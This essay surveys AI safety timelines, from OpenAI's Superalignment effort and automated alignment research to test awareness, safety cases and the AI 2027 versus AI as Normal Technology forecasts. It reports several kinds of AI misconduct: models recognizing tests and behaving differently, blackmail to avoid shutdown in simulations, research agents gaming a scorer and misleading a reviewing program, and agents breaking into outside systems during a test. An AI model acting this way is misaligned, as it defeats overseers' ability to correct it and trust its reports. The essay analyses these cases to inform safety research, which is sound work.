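OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team that would try to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike led the team. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over the four years.

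Developers at the time relied heavily on people to rate a model's answers, which stops working when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check that they could trust it, and then run many copies of it on the harder problem. Other AI systems would help people judge its work, an approach called scalable oversight. The team would also train some misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them.

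In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said his team wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques would make an automated researcher trustworthy. It wanted to have mostly finished building one by mid-2026, which would leave a year to use it.

The four-year deadline was more a target than an estimate. Leike said the team chose it because it was ambitious, seemed achievable, and would still be useful if AI improved very fast. He added that if models were still too weak to do alignment research in 2027, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. A safety date therefore means little unless we know whether it comes before the date of the capability it is meant to make safe.

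OpenAI also said that a solution would count as a success only if it included evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. That test is demanding, but it is much vaguer than the test for a working fusion plant, whose electricity output can be measured.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 people. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received close to the promised share and that executives routinely refused its requests for more computing power. One said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been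 "struggling for compute".

Superalignment's defenders, like fusion's, can argue that the project never received its full resources, and nobody can say what the team would have achieved with them. After Leike's criticism, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, described an approach that put more weight on testing current models than on theories about future ones.

### The research questions in late 2026

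Leike moved to the rival company Anthropic and kept working on the problem. In his essay *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he writes that the automated researcher is "in sight". By then, Anthropic's Claude models were writing almost all of his colleagues' research code and reading most of the transcripts they check for bad behaviour. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

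He is less satisfied with what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and which people judge badly. One example is deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe. His group spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for such tasks and made little progress, and he isn't sure why. He adds that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models produce.

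Leike thinks the team doesn't have to solve the whole problem itself. It needs a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it. That model could then work on aligning superintelligence. This is a sensible way to shrink the task, although deciding whether to trust the model's conclusions is itself a hard fuzzy task.

The field has built part of the automated researcher that the 2023 timetable called for by mid-2026. It has little more than half a year left to solve the core problem, and by OpenAI's own standard it has not yet done so, because it has not convinced the people it had to. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, argues that most current language models are pretty well aligned and that the hard part still lies ahead.

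### Why this might not be ordinary engineering

An engineer designing a bridge can calculate the load that would break it. AI developers have no comparable theory of failure, so they depend on tests. These tests may not show whether a model is aligned, because the model could detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of real situations, recognizes a share r of its tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognizes. Its measured failure rate is then m × (1 − r). By RAND's reasoning, 30,000 tests without a failure put the true rate below one in 10,000 if the model recognizes none of them, but only below one in 1,000 if it recognizes 90%. If it recognizes all of them, the tests provide no evidence about real use, however many there are.

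Test awareness also makes trends in measured failure rates unreliable. If the rate falls tenfold between two models, the newer one may be ten times safer, or it may be just as unsafe but recognize nine in ten tests and behave well on those.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that one set of training data had made the model much more aware of tests, and removed that data. The final model recognized fewer tests and also misbehaved less. Leike concludes from this, and from examining the models' internal workings, that test awareness accounts for only a small part of the recent improvement. That is reassuring about Anthropic's models at the end of 2025, but he says he can't speak for other companies' models, and a more capable model might hide its awareness better.

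The other big difference is that engineers in other fields have usually been able to fail and try again, while AI researchers may not be. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about AI, argue that people can't learn from an accident that kills everyone. If they are right, researchers have to succeed with the first dangerous system.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a similar argument that doesn't require an AI with plans of its own. Nobody can safely test a powerful system by putting it in a position to do serious harm, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these prove. If they judge wrongly, a company could deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake, whereas in physics later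 experiments expose such mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how researchers combine evidence. If ten studies would each miss a deceptive model 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, and every study fails when it is, the chance that all ten miss the model is at least 5%. Researchers who assumed the errors were independent would then be far too confident in the overall conclusion, even if every study was careful and honestly reported.

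The argument about mistakes depends on whether AI systems cause serious but limited harm before any of them can do irreversible harm. If they do, developers will get the feedback that Bowkis and colleagues say is missing, but it will help only if the early failures resemble the later ones. Neither side can show whether this will happen, and much of the disagreement about safety dates stems from this uncertainty.

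### Learning from smaller failures

People who disagree with the pessimists usually cite aviation. Early aircraft were very dangerous, but flying became extremely safe over several decades as investigators studied crashes and manufacturers and regulators changed designs and rules. They did this without first working out a complete theory.

Alignment researchers have had some success in the same way. Leike recalls being nervous in early 2025, when several companies' models cheated on programming tests or lied, and most would blackmail people in simulated scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers responded to the blackmail with some new training examples and prompts. He reports that this kind of behaviour fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and was still there when he wrote the following January.

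The evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. Leike calls them very imperfect but the best measure available. They show that developers can fix a failure within months once they can see it. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that more capable models have also become better aligned, but says the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes. A model that breaks rules half as often is no safer if each violation can do ten times as much damage.

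Aviation supports the view that people can make a dangerous technology safe without a full theory, but it became safe slowly, so it gives little support for expecting this in four years. The lessons of a crash also stay useful for a long time because new aircraft mostly resemble old ones, whereas each new level of AI capability can bring failures that earlier models were not capable enough to produce.

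A different reply is that the model doesn't have to be trustworthy if the world around it is well defended. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites. Companies responded by paying people to report weaknesses, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and they came to be used mainly for defense.

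Their essay is about people who misuse AI, but part of its argument also applies to AI that disobeys its users. A well-defended server resists an intruding agent no matter who or what is directing it. Such defences could bring forward the date when an imperfectly aligned system is safe enough to use.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge some of the argument's limits. They say attackers had the advantage for a time in the internet's early years, and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Attackers can also use a new capability at once, while defenders need time to organize. Their method suits threats that resemble familiar ones, and outside defences would help least against an AI that was better than the defenders at finding ways around those defences.

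### Can AI do the alignment research?

If AI can do much of the safety research, how long such work took in the past may be a poor guide to how long it will take. The best evidence that AI can do this research is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

The experiment covered ten common AI failures, including deception, flattering the user's opinions, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then used the method to train a small open model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the outcome, and the agents could read one another's results before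 trying again.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method scored 0 if it made no difference and 1 if it removed the failure completely. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every test to score above 0 overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability, and banned agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

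The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the improvement was often far from complete. In two comparisons on flattery, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people were paid $150. But the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the people got one attempt and couldn't revise it. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison, but the result does show that agents can search cheaply through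 many ideas when a computer can score them, as they do in mathematics.

In a smaller trial, the researchers tried something closer to the superalignment plan. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on that same audit, so the 65% may overstate how aligned the model was.

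A monitor that read all 1,601 attempts also found that the agents had cheated in 39 of them (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the winning methods came from an attempt the monitor had flagged. The researchers say these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so a similar monitor might catch less of the cheating by agents that tried harder to hide it.

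All ten failures already had good tests, and Bowkis and colleagues would expect agents to do well in such cases. They doubt that the success extends to judgements people can't check. Training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents built on the same model may also share those mistakes.

Automating alignment research could give people more work interpreting its results. Leike told Filan in 2023 that automating 99% of the tasks in alignment research would multiply its output a hundredfold. If the remaining 1% consists of deciding what the results mean, people would have a hundred times as many results to interpret. AI is therefore likely to speed up solutions to measurable failures, but may help much less with failures nobody has thought to measure.

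### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. So knowing about a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that advanced models reached real organizations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

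These incidents matter for release dates because developers need tests to show that a model is safe, and the tests had become dangerous. OpenAI now thinks it should train its most advanced models without live internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). That makes training and testing safer, but an offline imitation of the internet is less like real use, and a model may more easily recognize it as an imitation. Developers could then need more tests because they would learn less from each one.

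OpenAI responded to the summer's events by slowing down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run while it looked for more evidence of alignment. It later said it started that run on 28 August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September after disclosing more incidents. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI had published by 23 October, describes the resumption of training.

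Each pause lasted weeks, far shorter than the delays in fusion or self-driving cars. But OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough, and much of the work went into containment and monitoring, which engineers can improve quickly. The pauses are therefore very weak evidence of how long it would take to make the models themselves trustworthy.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. In mid-November, OpenAI was still citing it as a model it had held back. A forecaster who perfectly predicted the model's abilities could therefore still have got its release date wrong.

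In 2023 Leike said the situation he feared most was one in which a company has a system that is probably aligned, a few experts are still worried, and every week of delay costs a fortune. OpenAI has shown that a company can resist that pressure for at least several weeks. But the delay applies to one model, and OpenAI has kept selling advanced AI and releasing other products. Its *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, on 5 November.

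Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than earlier models or OpenAI had become stricter. The delay may be a one-off if the model was unusually bad, but if OpenAI raised its standard, later models will have to meet it too, and gaps between releases could grow. In its November post, OpenAI says that new requirements for evidence slow releases, which gives some support to the second explanation. eWeek reports that monitoring also adds 20% to computing overhead during development.

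### What a safety case would need

Other industries can decide whether something is safe enough to use without first setting a date. Their developers write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers write safety cases before building or releasing their most advanced systems.

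A shop might use an AI agent to issue refunds of up to $200 without anyone approving each one. The main claim of its safety case would be that the agent is safe enough for that job. Narrower claims might support this, such as that the agent makes a wrong refund less than once in 1,000 requests, that it can't reach any other system, and that staff will notice a sudden rise in refunds within an hour. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a trial on real requests, an attempt by security testers to break out, and a drill with fake refunds. The safety case must also include a reason to think that all this evidence together is enough. Bowkis and colleagues warn that this step can go wrong even when each piece of evidence is sound.

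The shop needs a new case if it later lets the agent change prices or if the developer replaces the underlying model.

OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any further frontier reinforcement learning run in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026). It described full safety cases as an aspiration and said that the unpredictable complexity of each new level of capability makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of finished models, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They say that developers should track how often models recognize that they are being tested and set a level at which work must stop.

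A safety case describes one system in one use. Turning it into a forecast requires knowing how far the present system falls short and how fast it is improving. If the refund agent now makes an error in one request in 100 and errors halve every six months, it will reach one in 1,000 in about 20 months. That estimate is only as reliable as the trial behind it, but a shop could check it every month and revise the date.

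Nobody can do this calculation for superintelligence. Researchers would have to support a claim such as "this system will not deceive the people who oversee it", and the most important failure might happen only once. They would need to know how often a model recognizes their tests, whether a fix that works on one generation still works on the next, and which of their methods would fail together. They would also have to agree on what risk of catastrophe is acceptable, which is not a technical question.

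The date would also depend on effort. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. A useful forecast would therefore give a different date for each level of effort, as the 1976 fusion plan did, and specify the level of capability that safety work has to keep ahead of.

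## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: two forecasts compared

In April 2025, within two weeks of each other, two groups published forecasts of advanced AI. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and surpass people at every task by the end of that year. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Both groups expect AI to become far more capable than it is now, but they disagree about how quickly that would change the rest of the world.

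### How AI 2027 gets from coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research, because a better model speeds up work on the next one. *AI 2027* measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

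| Date in the scenario | Development | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
| Mid-2027 | AI does most of the company's research | 10 |
| End of 2027 | Superintelligence | none given |

The last two rows follow a summary of *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

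A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. In AI 2027's scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 by March 2027, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times faster, because coding is just part of it. If coding took up three-quarters of a project and AI did it instantly, the remaining quarter would take as long as before, so the project would go four times faster.

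To go further, the AI needs "research taste", or judgement about what to study and which experiments to run. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains Agent-3 on research challenges until it improves at this too. The rest of the scenario depends heavily on that step, and research taste resembles the hard, fuzzy tasks that Jan Leike's group has struggled with.

AI 2027 forecasts that the acceleration will eventually end. If ordinary research would run into physical limits and diminishing returns after five to ten years, research at 100 times the speed would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

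AI 2027 bases its date for the superhuman coder mainly on METR's time horizons, with an allowance for the gap between METR's tasks and real work. It reasons that if the trend kept getting steeper, AI would by March 2027 complete 80% of software tasks that take a person years. The date depends on that acceleration continuing, because a steady trend would fall far short. Starting from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, doubling every four months gives about 11 hours by March 2027.

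### A title that misled people

When it was published, AI 2027 gave 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, but its forecasters' median dates (by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving) were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 18% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030. The most likely year is 2027, but the total passes 50% only in 2030.

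A critic in the LessWrong post *Comments on AI 2027* found the title very odd because, if the forecasters' own medians were right, events would discredit the warning just before people needed it. Something like this happened in January 2026, when newspapers reported a retreat from the forecast. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying a Guardian story, reports that the forecasters moved fully automated coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. Part of that apparent delay was only the difference between a most likely year and a median.

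Adding detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how specific it was. AI 2027 says that progress in 2027 could go about five times slower or faster than it depicts.

### What FutureSearch objected to

The forecasting company FutureSearch helped with the forecast for the superhuman coder but expected the coder to arrive much later, with a median of 2033. *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025) gives three main reasons.

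*AI as Normal Technology* argues that real experiments take weeks or months, and that both human and AI researchers need a lot of context about their organization. It acknowledges that *AI 2027*'s multiplier for the speed of AI research already includes time spent waiting for experiments, so the dispute is about how long the delay is. Nobody had good data on this in 2025.

FutureSearch also doubted that a leading company would devote most of its resources to AI for its own use when it could earn money from consumers. This objection has held up less well. Coding agents turned out to be both a research tool and a product, so AI companies haven't had to choose between internal use and revenue as sharply as FutureSearch expected.

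Finally, they thought governments would have time to intervene, and that this might matter more than anything else. The AI 2027 forecasts now exclude such delays by assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. That is reasonable for a model of technology, but anyone planning around actual dates has to add the delays back, including pauses like OpenAI's in 2026.

### How the authors graded their forecast

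*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the actual pace of change in each quantity in the scenario with the predicted pace. Averaged over categories, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this gave too much weight to computing power, the subject of 7 of the 15 predictions.

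The accuracy of AI 2027's predictions varied widely. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation hit $500 billion four months later than predicted. The leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, compared with the predicted three to nine months.

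Progress looked especially slow on "uplift", or how much AI speeds up research. One of the authors explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) raised their estimate of the overall pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. At 75%, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to the start of 2027 become 28, which puts automated coding in mid-2027. They counted the mid-2026 chapter as more of a miss, since China has not visibly merged its AI projects as it does in the scenario. They also do not think Anthropic and OpenAI have reached the level of security OpenBrain has in the scenario, since neither company is yet secure against AI agents.

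These grades are good evidence that AI 2027 captured the trends of 2025 and 2026, but much weaker evidence about its forecasts for 2027. According to the scenario's notes, the forecasts up to 2026 mostly extend straight lines, and the research feedback loop starts to bend those lines only afterwards. Stretching the whole timeline by a fixed percentage assumes that the loop works as described, only later.

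### Forecasting from uplift

The AI 2027 team no longer relies on time horizons alone, partly because nobody knows what horizon an AI needs before it can replace programmers. The team now forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Their favourite method uses coding uplift. If AI makes engineers twice as fast, uplift is 2, and the gain over working without AI is 1. The simplest version of the method assumes that this gain grows exponentially. If uplift is now *u*, the gain doubles every *d* months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, then the wait is

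*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates in August 2026 were *u* = 2, *d* = 5 months and *U* = 20, which give a wait of 21 months. Changing one or two of them moves the date a good deal:

| Present uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |

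The last row uses a figure that Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound. It comes from a METR study that found uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Even with this low starting value, the forecast date falls within four years, so the growth rate matters more here than the starting level.

The evidence for the growth rate is thin. It comes partly from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, which put uplift at 1.25 with one model and 4 with another about seven months later. The first figure is a median for 30 heavy users and the second is a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's earlier randomized trial, experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools.

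A reader of the August update raised a deeper problem. Uplift measures what people achieve with AI, but an automated coder must work without people. An AI that makes an engineer 100 times faster may produce nothing useful if nobody directs it. The authors' fuller model assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task at least as well as people, which may be right, but the uplift figures can't show it.

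They also forecast the automated coder from revenue and from time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this encouraging, but the agreement would mean more if different people had chosen the assumptions. They acknowledge that they could have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his estimates for the full one.

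Unlike fusion's forecast date, AI 2027's has moved both later and earlier. By the end of 2025, its forecasters expected AI to arrive later than they had at the start of the year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

### The case for decades

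Narayanan and Kapoor's essay adds a fourth stage to the three described in the opening section (methods, products and adoption), in which organizations change their structure, rules and habits to make good use of what people have adopted. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so a breakthrough in methods doesn't immediately affect the economy.

*AI as Normal Technology* points out that, at the product stage, a social media recommendation system can still need around a million lines of code, even though the machine-learning models inside it have become more general. It also argues that some knowledge comes only from experiments on people or organizations, such as drug trials and changes in economic policy. Societies won't let companies scale up these experiments as freely as a chess program can play games against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice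 and correction, but this took two decades because the loop could be expanded only when it was safe to do so.

"AI as Normal Technology" draws much of its evidence on adoption from high-stakes decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the essay, had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these still rely on simple, decades-old statistical models. The essay attributes this largely to safety, because complex models are harder to test, and cites Epic's sepsis model as an example.

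Agencies may also keep old models because newer ones would predict no better. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think much of human life is unpredictable, however clever the predictor is. If they are right, an agency that keeps a simple model isn't necessarily slow, and its caution would be weak evidence of how quickly people adopt AI that does help.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes what its authors see as the median outcome, without giving probabilities. When the AI 2027 team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be pretty much like 2025. They declined to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think political and institutional choices will shape those years. That is fair, but it makes their forecast hard to grade. A forecast that change will take decades can be proved wrong early only if change comes unusually fast, as with Rodney Brooks's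 "no earlier than" dates for driverless taxis.

### How fast businesses are adopting AI

Surveys of firms mostly fit the slow view. In the US Census Bureau's series, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, the share would double about every 28 months, compared with about every four months for METR's time horizons. McKinsey's survey of August 2026 found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating earnings stayed at 37%.

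The gains researchers have measured so far are useful but not revolutionary. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists productivity gains of 14–15% in customer support and 26% in software development, and a 50% increase in marketing output. Gains are smaller in work that requires deeper reasoning.

Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI #190*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter on AI. That is an annual rate of about $67 billion, above the $55 billion that AI 2027 forecast for its leading company in 2026. Many readers would have found the $55 billion figure absurd in April 2025.

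Both kinds of evidence can be right, because a survey of firms counts one trial subscription the same as a whole department of agents. Revenue can multiply while the share of firms using AI barely moves, if existing customers spend far more. Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that intensity of use matters more than the number of users, so the very fast growth in revenue, a crude measure of intensity, is awkward for them. But that growth doesn't show that customers have reorganized their work, as factories did before electricity made them more productive.

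Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, makes a better case against the familiar user numbers. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently only doubled that over the next year. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. In each case, far more people had access to AI than made serious use of it.

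But the newsletter also reports that use of reasoning models went up dramatically after OpenAI built software into GPT-5 that chooses a model for the user, so people didn't have to learn a new habit. Some barriers to adoption may therefore be product faults that a company can fix quickly, although a company can't remove malpractice law or hospital payment rules this way.

### Has the research feedback loop started?

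AI 2027's forecast depends on the answer to this question. According to an index Anthropic published in September 2026, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude models did the rating, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. The company had not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

AI can lead much more of the work without making research much faster. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. In practice AI also speeds up the work that people lead, but any essential part of the process that stays slow still limits the overall speed.

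By November, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

AI 2027 responded by bringing its dates forward sharply. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than a superhuman coder, moved from about 2030 to 2027. AI 2027 now gives a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. It calculates that, on METR's estimate, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario.

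The estimate can be roughly compared with the scenario's multiplier, which counts only improvements in algorithms. The scenario treats these as about half of all progress, with more computing power making up the other half. If AI's contribution came entirely through algorithms, a doubling of overall progress with 80% of the increase due to AI would imply a multiplier of about 2.6, close to the scenario's value around the end of 2026. METR's low figure implies about 1.5, the scenario's value for early 2026, and its high figure implies about 4.2, slightly more than the scenario reaches in March 2027. Anthropic could therefore be most of a year behind the scenario or several months ahead of it.

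In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its case on automated research, and that the company's survey of its own staff was weak evidence. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. These criticisms make a doubling reported by METR more persuasive than one reported by Anthropic.

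Ramez Naam found that agents do much worse on OpenAI's real research tasks than benchmarks suggest, which is evidence for the opposite conclusion. A measure of overall progress could partly address his objection, since it doesn't depend on agents finishing whole tasks on their own. But if the measure consists of benchmark scores, his objection applies to it too.

Executives have started to talk as if AI were already improving AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to The Random Archivist in *2027*, a personal newsletter. But Brin had a new model to promote, and researchers and models working together on the next version could mean anything from modest help by the models to a takeoff.

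Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's share of AI research to rise gradually, without a runaway moment. They note that AI development has relied heavily on AI for years. They also worry that more research doesn't mean more new ideas, citing a study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects that found new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields with more papers. The study concerns human readers, who can't read every paper. Automated researchers could, but if they all run on the same model, they may share its blind spots.

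As of November 2026, AI has probably begun to speed up AI research meaningfully, but nobody has shown that each gain leads to a larger one. Zvi, who shares many of the fears expressed in AI 2027, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less than 50% likely.

### Faster research and slower use

Suppose a medical AI takes two years to develop, five years to test in trials and another ten to reach most hospitals. Making development ten times faster shortens the total from 17 years to just over 15. This is the core of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, and why they don't regard self-improving AI as the main point of disagreement. In their view, many limits on AI lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by redesigning itself.

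Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, made a similar point to the Guardian in January. He expects enormous inertia in the real world to delay any complete change in society.

AI 2027 accepts much of the case that ordinary AI will be adopted slowly. In its scenario, personal assistants struggle to find regular users in 2025, and procurement rules slow the Pentagon down in 2026. But the scenario centres on a feedback loop inside one AI company, which keeps its best models to itself while they build their successors. Slow adoption elsewhere would hardly affect this loop, because the company already wants the technology and needs no patients, insurers or licences to use it.

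AI 2027 also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could shorten the later stages. Lifland shortens his own timelines to allow for AI that designs computer hardware, runs its production and automates the wider economy. Such an AI would develop products, train customers and redesign factories, work that people did slowly when electricity was being adopted. It could not finish a five-year trial of cancer outcomes in a month, or change the law by itself. Industries delayed by a shortage of skilled work would therefore speed up much more than those delayed by biology or legislation.

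Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that they don't expect AI to be far more capable than people who use AI, except in a few activities where speed is decisive, such as chess. If they are right, no system would be powerful enough to overcome the obstacles. AI 2027 clearly takes the opposite view, and past technologies can't show which view is right because none of them did research.

*AI as Normal Technology* is harder to defend on risk. It says that benefits and risks arise primarily when companies deploy AI, not while they develop it. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If that test counts as deployment, then an AI company deploys its models whenever it trains or tests them with access to outside systems, and slow adoption by everyone else offers little protection.

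### What the two sides agree on

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the two worldviews are so different that mixing them would probably be incoherent, which seems too strong. Research could accelerate sharply inside AI companies while hospitals and courts change slowly, and neither forecast rules this out. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge that a reader can accept their argument about the economy without accepting the one about safety.

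The two groups also agreed on a good deal in a joint statement, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in late 2025 with the help of the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody develops AGI in a strong sense, that such an AGI would not be normal if it came soon, and that it might not arrive this decade. They expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon while still failing at some everyday tasks, and they thought governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

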